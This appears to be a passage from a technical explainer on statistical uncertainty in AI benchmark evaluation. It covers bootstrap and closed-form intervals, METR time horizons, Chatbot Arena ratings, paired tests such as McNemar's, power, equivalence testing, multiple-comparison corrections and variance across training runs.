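A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples at more than one level, such as items and then answers within each item. It tends to overstate the standard error somewhat, because the items' average scores already vary partly from answer noise, and resampling the answers adds more. If a model answers each item eight times and its chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the standard error comes out about 8% too large. Resampling whole items, with all their answers attached, avoids this.

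### Scores that are not plain averages

The bootstrap saves the most work when a formula would be hard to derive. For the F1 score of 0.75 in the earlier example, an analyst repeatedly resamples the 500 yes-or-no cases, counts the true positives, false alarms and misses, and recomputes F1 each time. The resulting standard error is close to the delta method's 0.027, and the same procedure works for almost any other score.

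Medians are another case for the bootstrap, because their closed-form standard error depends on how densely the scores lie around the median, which is hard to estimate from few items. André and colleagues note that formulas for medians and trimmed means exist, but analysts seldom use them.

For rankings, the analyst redraws the items once per replicate for all models together, then ranks the models again. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with 100 forecasting tasks. Each repetition draws 100 tasks with replacement, keeps the errors of all models on each drawn task, and computes how often one model beats another and by how much it reduces the error. After 1,000 repetitions, the percentile interval describes how the comparison might change with a different selection of tasks. The 100 tasks come from 96 datasets, so nearly all of them are separate clusters.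 Other forecasting benchmarks reuse one dataset with several forecast lengths, and there the dataset would be the better unit to redraw.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bootstraps a score that comes from a fitted curve. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve as

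P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The suite behind the estimates in that note has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. A family contains between one and 20 tasks, and the model attempts each task several times.

METR's bootstrap redraws the task families, then the tasks within each chosen family, then the attempts at each chosen task. It refits the curve to each resample. METR has used this method since its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the intervals, and gives the computing time as one reason for keeping the curve simple.

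Resampling attempts alone would not be enough, because repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and reports that 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures. The share would have been about 60% if success depended only on the task's length and independent luck.

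METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The earlier estimate, from a suite of 170 tasks, was 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The newer suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which extra bootstrap replicates could not have achieved.

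These are percentile intervals, and the choice of method matters when results are this skewed. A basic interval from the same percentiles would run from −89 to 470 minutes, which includes impossible negative task lengths. The basic interval would run from about 140 to 602 minutes if it were calculated from the logarithm of the horizon. The percentile interval is the same on either scale.

The intervals widen again when a model can do most of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to the suite being nearly saturated. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this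 suite. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A bootstrap interval that allows for a different choice of tasks can be the wrong one for comparing two results on the same tasks. When METR moved its tests to different software, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. A test on the task-by-task differences in METR's report found that o3 had scored significantly higher with the old software. The bootstrap interval for the old figure ran from 49 to 171 minutes, which easily includes the new figure, but most of that width came from how much the result could change with other tasks, and both setups used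 the same ones.

Bootstrap intervals also don't reveal mistakes in the analysis, because every replicate repeats them. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 above predate the correction.

The shape of the curve is a similar assumption. METR tried several alternatives and found that, with reasonable choices, recent models' horizons generally stayed inside the existing intervals, which are very wide. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, because tasks of two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. This moved some weaker models' horizons outside METR's intervals. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's curve did.

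The intervals also omit uncertainty about the human times, because each replicate treats them as exact. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that correcting for this noise could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that including the noise widens the intervals by 14%. It also found that a systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which matters more than the extra width.

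### Ratings on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its ratings also come from a fitted statistical model, but its operators now use closed-form confidence intervals.

The ratings originally followed the Elo system from chess, which updates them after each vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that started the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and gives steadier ratings. If two models have ratings ξ₁ and ξ₂, the probability that the first wins is

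1 / (1 + e^(ξ₂ − ξ₁)).

An analyst can bootstrap the ratings by redrawing the votes and refitting the ratings thousands of times. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared a bootstrap with a formula, the sandwich estimator, and preferred the formula after a simulation. The estimator combines how sharply the fit worsens as the ratings move away from their best values with how much individual votes vary in the direction they pull the ratings. With many independent votes, its standard errors remain valid even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the voting only approximately. LMArena, which now runs the Chatbot Arena site, lists closed-form intervals among the upgrades in its current ranking software.

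Similar formulas exist for METR's curve, but METR has much less data than Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 130,000 votes by the end of 2023, enough for a normal approximation to work well for models with many votes. METR has about 80 task families, and the uncertainty around its estimates for strong models is very lopsided, so a symmetric interval would describe it poorly, at least without a change of scale.

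Formula-based and bootstrap intervals both require choosing the right sampling unit. If a few visitors cast many of the votes and have consistent tastes, their votes form clusters. Either kind of interval would then be too narrow if it treated every vote as an independent draw.

Arena also reports the uncertainty of each model's rank as a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have, based on the confidence intervals of all the models. For example, a model in fourth place might have a spread from second to sixth if its interval overlaps those of several neighbours. This method does not require ranking the models again in thousands of replicates.

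### Where resampling falls short

A bootstrap only resamples results that the test has already produced. After a perfect score, such as 20 of 20, every resample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width, and none of the four methods for computing it fixes this.

Scores that depend on a single extreme item, such as a model's worst result on any item, cause a related problem. About 63% of replicates include the worst observed item, and none can include a worse one. The interval therefore stops at the observed value, even though new items could easily give a worse result.

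Percentile intervals are also too narrow on short tests when the scores do vary. The standard deviation of the replicates is only √((n − 1)/n) times the usual estimate of the standard error, and the percentile method lacks the t distribution's allowance for error in that estimate. With ten items and roughly normal scores, these two effects together make the percentile interval about 18% narrower than the t interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals on short right-or-wrong tests contained the true rate less often than they should.

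A bootstrap over clusters, like the clustered formula, needs many clusters. With only the ten original requests behind a single area of law in EU-Agent-Bench, it would tend to give an interval that is too narrow, even though it resamples the right unit.

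## Significance tests for comparing two trained models

Model A scored 84% and model B scored 81% on the same 500 items. A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two trained models were equally good. Here, p is about 0.21 if the analyst treats the two scores as independent, and about 0.04 if the analyst compares the models item by item. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this gap is significant only in the item-by-item comparison.

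### Higher scores and overlapping intervals

Two equally good models rarely get the same score. If a coin toss decided which model was correct on each of the 55 items where A and B disagree, one model would lead by at least five items, or one percentage point, about 60% of the time.

The evidence for small leads on real benchmarks is often this weak. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests AI agents that look up facts and calculate with them. On its 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a gap with a p-value of 0.243. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, had a p-value below 0.001.

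Many readers check instead whether the two models' 95% intervals overlap. A's interval runs from 80.8% to 87.2% and B's from 77.6% to 84.4%, so they do. But this check is too strict. The intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 6.7 points here. For independent scores it is the variances that add, not the standard errors, so the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.64² + 1.75²) = 2.40 points,

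and a gap of 4.7 points would already be significant. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on wildlife counts, put the false-alarm rate of the overlap check below 1% and found that comparing 84% intervals comes close to a proper 5% test. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "overlap means no significant difference" among the false readings of intervals.

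Dividing the three-point gap by 2.40 gives z = 1.25 and the p-value of 0.21. This unpaired test is right if the models answered different items, or if their developers published only the scores. But A and B answered the same items, and neither the unpaired test nor the 84% rule uses that fact.

### The paired standard error

Let dᵢ be A's score on item i minus B's. It is 1 on the 35 items that only A got right, −1 on the 20 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 445. The average of these differences is the three-point gap. Their variance is the share of items with a disagreement minus the square of the gap:

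Var(d) = 55/500 − 0.03² = 0.1091.

Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.48 points. The gap is 2.03 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.042 and a 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.9 points.

The standard error fell from 2.40 to 1.48 because A and B tend to succeed on the same items. In general,

SE²(A − B) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. If A's and B's successes were unrelated, both would be right on 68% of the items. They are both right on 77%, which makes r about 0.62. An unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores, and most of that bad luck cancels in the difference. With equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. Language models usually find the same items hard, so r is usually positive, but a negative r would make the paired standard error the larger one.

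An outsider can't compute the correlation r from two published scores, so Miller asks developers to publish it, along with the difference and its standard error, for each pair of models they compare. The correlation also creates a problem for leaderboards. Wang points out that one error bar per model can't work for every comparison, because the error of a difference depends on which two models are compared.

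### McNemar's test and its exact form

For right-or-wrong scores, the classic paired test is the one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Items on which the models agree add the same amount to both scores, so the models have equal accuracy exactly when a disagreement is equally likely to favour either of them. Write b for the items that only A got right and c for those that only B got right. If the models are equally good, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses, with a mean of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. Standardising it gives

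z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 15/√55 = 2.02,

and p = 0.043. Statisticians often report the square of z, 4.09, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which gives the same p-value.

Items on which the two models agree affect the size of the gap, but they don't help decide which model is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to shorten a test for damage from model compression. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and found 5,604 questions on which the result never changed. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between the original model and one compressed version.

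The *exact* form of McNemar's test uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. The probability of 35 or more heads in 55 tosses of a fair coin is 2.9%. Doubling this to account for an equally large lead by B gives a two-sided p-value of 0.058. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which skips the doubling, because they only want to know whether compression made a model worse. A one-sided test would give p = 0.029 for A and B, but it is valid only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the results.

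The exact test is valid for any number of disagreements, but with five or fewer its p-value is always above 0.05. It is also somewhat strict, because the possible p-values come in steps. With 55 disagreements, a 35–20 split gives 0.058 and the next one, 36–19, gives 0.030, so testing at the 0.05 level has a false-alarm rate of only 3%. The *mid-p* version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.044 for the 35–20 split.

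### The permutation test and the paired bootstrap

A *permutation test* can handle partial credit, which McNemar's test can't. The analyst tosses a coin for each item, swaps the two models' scores if it lands heads, and then recomputes the average difference across all items. The analyst repeats this for, say, 10,000 rounds, and the p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The test assumes that if the models don't differ, the labels "A" and "B" are interchangeable on every item, which is a little stronger than assuming equal average accuracy. For right-or-wrong scores, swapping matters only on items where the models disagree, so with enough rounds the result matches the exact test's 0.058.

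The *paired bootstrap* resamples items, keeping both models' scores for each item together, and recomputes the gap. It estimates how much the gap would vary with other items, without assuming that the models are equal, and the analyst checks whether the interval contains zero. For A and B, A ties or trails B in about 2.4% of replicates, and doubling that gives a p-value of about 0.05. The lower end of the percentile interval is so near zero that, with 10,000 replicates, it will be 0 in some runs and 0.2 points in others.

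| Test | p-value for A and B | Assumption, besides independent items |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired normal | 0.21 | The two scores are unrelated |
| Paired normal | 0.042 | Enough items for a normal curve |
| McNemar | 0.043 | Enough disagreements for a normal curve |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.044 | Half weight for the observed split |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.048 | The sample resembles the population |
| Exact McNemar | 0.058 | None |
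| Permutation | 0.058 | Labels are interchangeable under equality |

Related items make these tests overconfident too, unless the analyst swaps or redraws whole clusters or applies Miller's clustered formula to the differences. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro in which two neighbouring models on a leaderboard were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. If the benchmark's 14 subjects are treated as clusters, the test needs 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains, because the lead came mostly from particular subjects. Subjects may be the wrong cluster, though, since a new edition of the exam would probably cover the same ones.

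### What the p-value means

Greenland and colleagues define the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed value if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis of no difference. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that models A and B have a 4% chance of being equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. The assumptions also include honest reporting, so if the analyst ran several comparisons and published only the one with the smallest p-value, that p-value no longer has its stated meaning.

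A p-value just below 0.05 is almost the same evidence as one just above it. The paired tests in the table use the same 55 disagreements, yet some give p-values below 0.05 and others above. If A had missed one of the 35 items that only it got right, McNemar's p-value would have risen from 0.043 to 0.057. Kotawala found a real example on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 items. The language model gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 from McNemar's test and 0.054 from the exact form. Both p-values come from the same data, so reporting one as a discovery and the other as a failure would reflect only the choice of test.

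P-values also vary widely from one set of items to the next. Suppose A's true lead is three points and someone repeats the comparison many times, each time with 500 new items. In 80% of the repeats, the p-value would fall between 0.001 and 0.45. Only about half of all repeats would reach significance.

An analyst should still choose the test in advance, because picking the smallest of seven p-values raises the false-alarm rate. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, five paired tests had false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of 5%. The exact and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test detected slightly fewer real differences than the ordinary version, mid-p and the bootstrap. For right-or-wrong scores, McNemar's test or mid-p is a sensible default when the models disagree on a few dozen items, and the exact test suits fewer disagreements. For partial-credit scores,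 Kübler and colleagues recommend the permutation test.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. The observed gap varies around the true gap, and it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that line, or 2.80 in total. Solving for the number of items gives

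n = 2.80² × Var(d) / δ²,

where δ is the true gap as a fraction, such as 0.03. The result depends heavily on how often the models disagree:

| True gap | Models disagree on 11% of items | Models disagree on 20% of items | Different items for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,600 | 15,700 | 22,600 each |
| 3 points | 950 | 1,740 | 2,500 each |
| 5 points | 340 | 620 | 900 each |

The first column matches A and B's rate of disagreement, and the last uses their accuracies. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed. Miller works through a similar example with assumed score distributions, finds that 969 items are needed to detect a three-point gap, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions.

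Solving the formula for the gap gives the smallest true gap that a test set of fixed size can reliably detect. With 500 items and the rate at which A and B disagree, this is about 4.1 points. The test mostly misses smaller true gaps, and those that do reach significance look larger than they are. If A's true lead were one point, the test would have about 10% power, and any significant result would show a lead of at least 2.9 points.

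Averaging several answers per item also raises power, because it reduces the answer noise in the differences. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 with an unpaired test, by about 8 with a paired test, and by two to four with pairing and averaging together.

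Standard power-analysis software can lead users to test too few items. For two models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, Kotawala's formula requires 1,028 shared items. Three common tools give a figure for unpaired comparisons, which a user may naturally try to correct by multiplying by 1 − r. The result is 515, about half the number needed, because the tools' figure includes the variance of only one score, while a difference includes the variance of both. Miller's sample-size formula is paired, since it subtracts the covariance between the models, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

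*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises setting δ to the smallest change that would alter a decision, rather than the difference the analyst hopes to report. For rare failures, this can require very large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a successor that halves the rate. Eight safety test suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect this improvement. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per model, if the two sets of results are independent.

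### Showing that two models are equivalent

A result of p > 0.05 does not show that two models are equally good. The unpaired test of A and B gave p = 0.21, and its interval for the gap, from −1.7 to 7.7 points, includes both zero and a large difference. With few test items, the result will almost always be non-significant, so treating non-significance as equality would let someone make two models appear equal by using too few items.

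An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two models differ meaningfully and looks for evidence that they don't. The analyst chooses a margin within which a difference would not matter, such as two points, and then tests two hypotheses, that model A is better than model B by at least the margin and that it is worse by at least the margin. Each gets a one-sided test at the 5% level. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

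Suppose an engineer compresses A to make it cheaper to run. The compressed copy fails on 12 items that A got right and succeeds on 10 that A got wrong. McNemar's test gives p = 0.67, which is little evidence of either a difference or equivalence. A's lead is 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The copy is therefore equivalent to A within two points, but the data do not establish equivalence within one point. If the two were equally accurate, establishing equivalence within one point with 80% power would take about 3,800 items.

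A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stores some intermediate results at lower precision. Its accuracy over 20,282 items was 0.29 points lower than the original's, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Their standard error of 0.14 points gives a 90% confidence interval for the loss of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points. The modified model is probably worse, but it is equivalent to the original for anyone who can tolerate a loss of one point.

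### Many comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances accumulate. If two equally good models take 20 unrelated benchmarks, the probability of at least one significant difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Comparing 20 equally good models on one benchmark makes a false positive even more likely, because they form 190 pairs. The pairs share models, so the formula above doesn't apply directly. If the scores have normal errors and every pair is equally correlated, the top and bottom models will differ significantly about 92% of the time.

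The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. With 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, even if the tests are related. A's lead over B would no longer be significant after this correction. Detecting a true three-point gap with 80% power at this threshold would take about 1,800 items instead of 950.

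The *Holm correction* gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If an analyst compares A with four rivals and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.043, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125, so only the first difference is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four are significant. The guarantee holds because, if k of the pairs are truly equal, a false alarm requires at least one of them to have a p-value below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

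Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences harder to detect on large leaderboards. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which makes 666 pairs and a strictest significance threshold of 0.000075. With 100 simulated respondents, the correction raised the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Offsetting that increase would take nearly three times as many respondents.

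Researchers who can tolerate a few false alarms among many findings often use the *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies it to McNemar tests between all pairs of its models. Most pairs differed significantly, but models with nearly equal scores did not.

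Some papers test each model only against the top scorer. In *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict which hospital patients are ready to switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They used a paired bootstrap, divided the significance threshold by the number of models tested against the best, and printed in bold every model not significantly different from it. Bolding several models is more honest than naming a single winner, provided that readers don't take it to mean the models are equal. But the correction is slightly too weak, because the same data determined which model was best. With four equally good models, this procedure would find at least one significantly worse than the top scorer about 8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

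An analyst can also account for the selection within the test. When Kübler and colleagues look for the benchmark on which a compressed model lost most, they simulate a coin toss for each disagreement on every benchmark and record the largest standardised drop in each round. The p-value is the share of rounds in which that drop is at least as large as the observed one.

### Picking the best checkpoint on the test set

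Choosing a model by its test score is a hidden form of multiple comparison. A training run usually saves many checkpoints, snapshots of the weights at different moments. Suppose a developer scores 20 of them on the 500 test items and reports the highest score. If all 20 are equally good and any two disagree on 11% of the items, the highest score will average about two percentage points above their true accuracy.

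A paired test does not correct for choosing the best checkpoint on the test items. If the other model is equally good but had only one checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint will beat it significantly about 21% of the time, whereas the false-win rate in that direction should be 2.5%. Checkpoints from a single run may disagree less often than assumed here, which makes the inflation smaller. At 4% disagreement, the score of the best of 20 checkpoints is still about 1.2 points too high. The usual remedy is to choose checkpoints, prompts and settings on separate validation items and to use the test items once, for the final comparison.

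### The dispute over significance testing

Some critics think these tests don't measure what a developer wants to know, which is how likely A is to be better and by how much. A p-value is instead the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the two models were exactly equal. Two different models almost never are, so whether the test rejects the hypothesis that they are equal depends mainly on the number of items. A non-significant result gives the developer no basis for a decision. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues made this case for machine learning in *Time for a Change* (2017). They proposed a Bayesian analysis that gives three probabilities: that A is better by a margin that matters, that B is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

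With a uniform prior over the four groups of items and a margin of one point, there is a 91% probability that A is better than B by more than the margin. The probability that the two are practically equivalent is 9%, and the probability that B is better by more than a point is less than 1%. These probabilities are easier to use than p = 0.04. Bowyer and colleagues also favour Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons on short tests, where normal and bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

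The probabilities depend on the prior, though. Under the uniform prior, very large gaps are plausible. If B is a minor variant of A, an analyst might instead expect a gap of about a point in either direction, and use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The probability that A is better at all then falls from 98% to 87%, and the probability that it is better by more than a point from 91% to 47%. Choosing between the priors means deciding how much to trust 500 items, a decision that a p-value leaves to the reader. With the uniform prior, the probability that B is better (2.2%) is exactly half the mid-p value, so the two approaches draw the same information from the data about which model is ahead.

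Critics are also right that tiny differences can be statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, any difference between the models becomes significant, however small. Yet both models would score 100% if they gave their most frequent answer to each question, so the difference might not matter to a user.

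An interval for the difference answers most of this objection, because it gives both the size of the gap and its uncertainty. The interval for A's lead runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points, so the lead could be negligible or substantial, which "p = 0.04" doesn't show. The compressed Llama model's 0.29-point loss is significant, but its interval shows that it is small. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests. With intervals, they are less likely to declare that an effect does or doesn't exist and more likely to discuss how large it might be, though many still overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

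## What changes when the claim is about a training method

Model A leads model B by three points, with z = 2.03 on the paired test. But A's developers may want to show that their training method is better. Running both methods again would produce two different models, and the gap between them might be one point or five. The paired test doesn't measure this variation because it treats the two trained models as fixed.

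### The variance with a training term

A model's distribution-wise accuracy, a, is its accuracy over the whole population of items. This is a fixed number for one trained model, but each run of a training method produces a new value of a. A claim about the method concerns the average of those values.

The score of a single run can miss that average for two reasons. The n test items are a sample, so the score differs from the model's own a, and a differs from the method's average. Given the model, the expected score is exactly a, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add:

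Var(score) = E[a(1 − a)]/n + Var(a).

The first term is the familiar item term, including answer noise, averaged over runs. The second is the variance of distribution-wise accuracy between runs. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) calls the first evaluation noise and the second training instability. A longer test reduces only evaluation noise.

When an analyst compares two methods, each adds its own training term. Pairing the items removes neither, because the two training runs are independent. Suppose that the true accuracy of each method's models varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. For A and B, the item part of the variance is 1.48², or 2.18, and the training parts add 1 each:

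SE(gap) = √(2.18 + 1 + 1) = 2.04 points.

The three-point gap now has z = 1.47 and a p-value of 0.14, and its 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0 points. The same 500 answers are fairly good evidence that model A beats model B, but weak evidence that A's training method beats B's.

Leaving out the training terms causes more false positives on a longer test. If the two methods were equally good on average, the paired test on 500 items would find a significant difference about 16% of the time, instead of 5%. With 5,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, it would do so about 54% of the time. The longer test measures the two models more precisely, so it more often detects a real difference between them that is due to luck in training.

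### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging the scores of k runs divides the training term by k. It also reduces part of the item noise. Some items are hard for nearly every model that a method produces, so a test with many of them lowers all k scores together. Other items trip up one run and not the next, and that luck averages out. Write V for the per-item variance that all runs share and W for the per-item variance specific to a run. Then

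Var(average score) = V/n + W/(nk) + Var(a)/k.

The gap between two methods follows the same pattern. How its item noise divides into the two parts is unknown for A and B, so the table gives two cases, both with a one-point spread in true accuracy:

| Runs per method | Standard error of the gap, all item noise shared | Standard error of the gap, half of it specific to a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
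| 3 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited | 1.48 | 1.04 |

If five runs of each method still gave a gap of three points, z would be 1.87 in the first case and 2.29 in the second. Most of the gain in precision comes from the first few runs. After that, the main limit on precision is the sample of 500 items.

The number of runs a comparison needs therefore depends on the length of the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, the standard error must be at most 3/2.80, or 1.07 points. If all the item noise is shared, no number of runs is enough with 500 items. Each method needs 36 runs with 1,000 items, four with 2,000, and three with 5,000. For a true gap of one point, each method needs 16 runs even with unlimited items. These figures treat the one-point spread as known. An analyst who has to estimate it from the same runs needs more runs.

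### Why adding the seed spread counts some noise twice

Nobody observes a directly. An analyst who trains a method with several seeds sees only the test scores, and it is tempting to take their standard deviation as the training noise and combine it with the item error. But scores on a shared test set vary between runs with a variance of about

Var(a) + W/n,

and W/n is already in the item term. The sum counts it twice.

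In an extreme case, every run of A's method gets a fresh random 84% of the items right. All the models are equally accurate over the population, so there is no training instability, but their scores on 500 items would still have a standard deviation of 1.64 points. Combining that with the usual item error, also 1.64 points, gives a standard error of 2.32 points for a single score instead of the correct 1.64.

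Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proves in general that, averaged over possible test sets, the variance of test scores between runs is at least as large as the variance of distribution-wise accuracy. Jordan also derives an estimator that removes the excess, which is most of the observed variance for standard image classifiers. The estimator requires each run's result on every test item. Without those results, adding the uncorrected variance between runs makes the interval too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

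### Three seeds say little

The spread between seeds is itself an estimate, and with few seeds it is a poor one. If the scores vary roughly normally between runs, Student's t distribution gives the multiplier that replaces 1.96:

| Runs | 95% multiplier | Margin around the average, if the observed standard deviation is 1 point | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 points | 0.5 to 6.3 points |
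| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 points | 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 points | 0.7 to 1.8 points |

Three training runs with different seeds that score 83%, 84% and 85% give an average of 84% and a 95% confidence interval from 81.5% to 86.5%. Using 1.96 as the multiplier would give a much narrower interval, but its coverage would be only 81%. When comparing two methods, the analyst can pool their spreads if they seem similar, which lowers the correct multiplier to 2.8 for three runs of each.

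Even a correct interval from seeds describes only the method's average score on the 500 items tested. Every run uses the same items, so an unlucky selection lowers every score by a similar amount and leaves the spread between them unchanged. With five seeds and an observed standard deviation of one point, the interval's margin is 1.2 points, while the choice of items alone could contribute a margin of up to 3.2. Eve and colleagues point to the limiting case of an algorithm with no random choices. It gives the same score every time, so retraining it on the same data reveals nothing about either the items or the training set.

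To include both kinds of noise, an analyst can cover the item part by averaging each method's results on an item over its runs, taking the difference between the two averages, and computing the standard error over items as before. The training part, Var(a)/k for each method, has to be estimated from differences between runs.

### Which runs count as repetitions

Rerunning a method with a new seed leaves the training data alone, and also the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that the developer chooses before training. Whether those should vary too depends on the claim:

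| What changes between runs | What the comparison is about |
|---|---|
| Seed | The method with this training data and these settings |
| Seed and training data | The method with these settings, on training sets of this kind and size |
| Seed, training data and search for settings | The whole procedure, including its tuning |
| All settings, drawn at random | The family of models one architecture can produce |

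Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argue for the third row. In their formal model, a learning pipeline first searches for good settings and then trains with them, and both steps involve chance. If a researcher searches once and then trains ten times, all ten runs use the settings from that one search. A lucky search for method A's settings raises all ten scores, and more runs with the same settings don't correct for it.

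Repeating the search each time is ideal but takes a lot of computing. Bouthillier and colleagues allowed 200 trials per search, so ten repetitions would take about 2,000 training runs per method. Their alternative, which used 51 times less computing, is to search once and then vary everything else, including the initial weights, the order of the data and the division into training and test sets. The added variation makes individual scores scatter more, but it also leaves the runs with less in common, so their average lies closer to the one the ideal procedure would give.

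Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to comparisons that vary only the seed. To compare the best model each architecture can produce, Bethard would choose the seed on validation data like any other setting, because most seeds yield models that are worse than the best. To compare the families of models that two architectures can produce, Bethard would draw all the settings at random, because settings other than the seed matter too and varying the seed alone samples only a "small biased slice" of each family. Of the 85 language-processing articles Bethard read, 24 compared models by varying only the seed.

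The advice to choose the best seed assumes that a seed that does well on validation data will also do well on new items. If it doesn't, the choice mostly reflects noise. Jordan found almost no carry-over from validation data to new items in standard image classifiers, but a good deal in the unstable fine-tuning of one language model.

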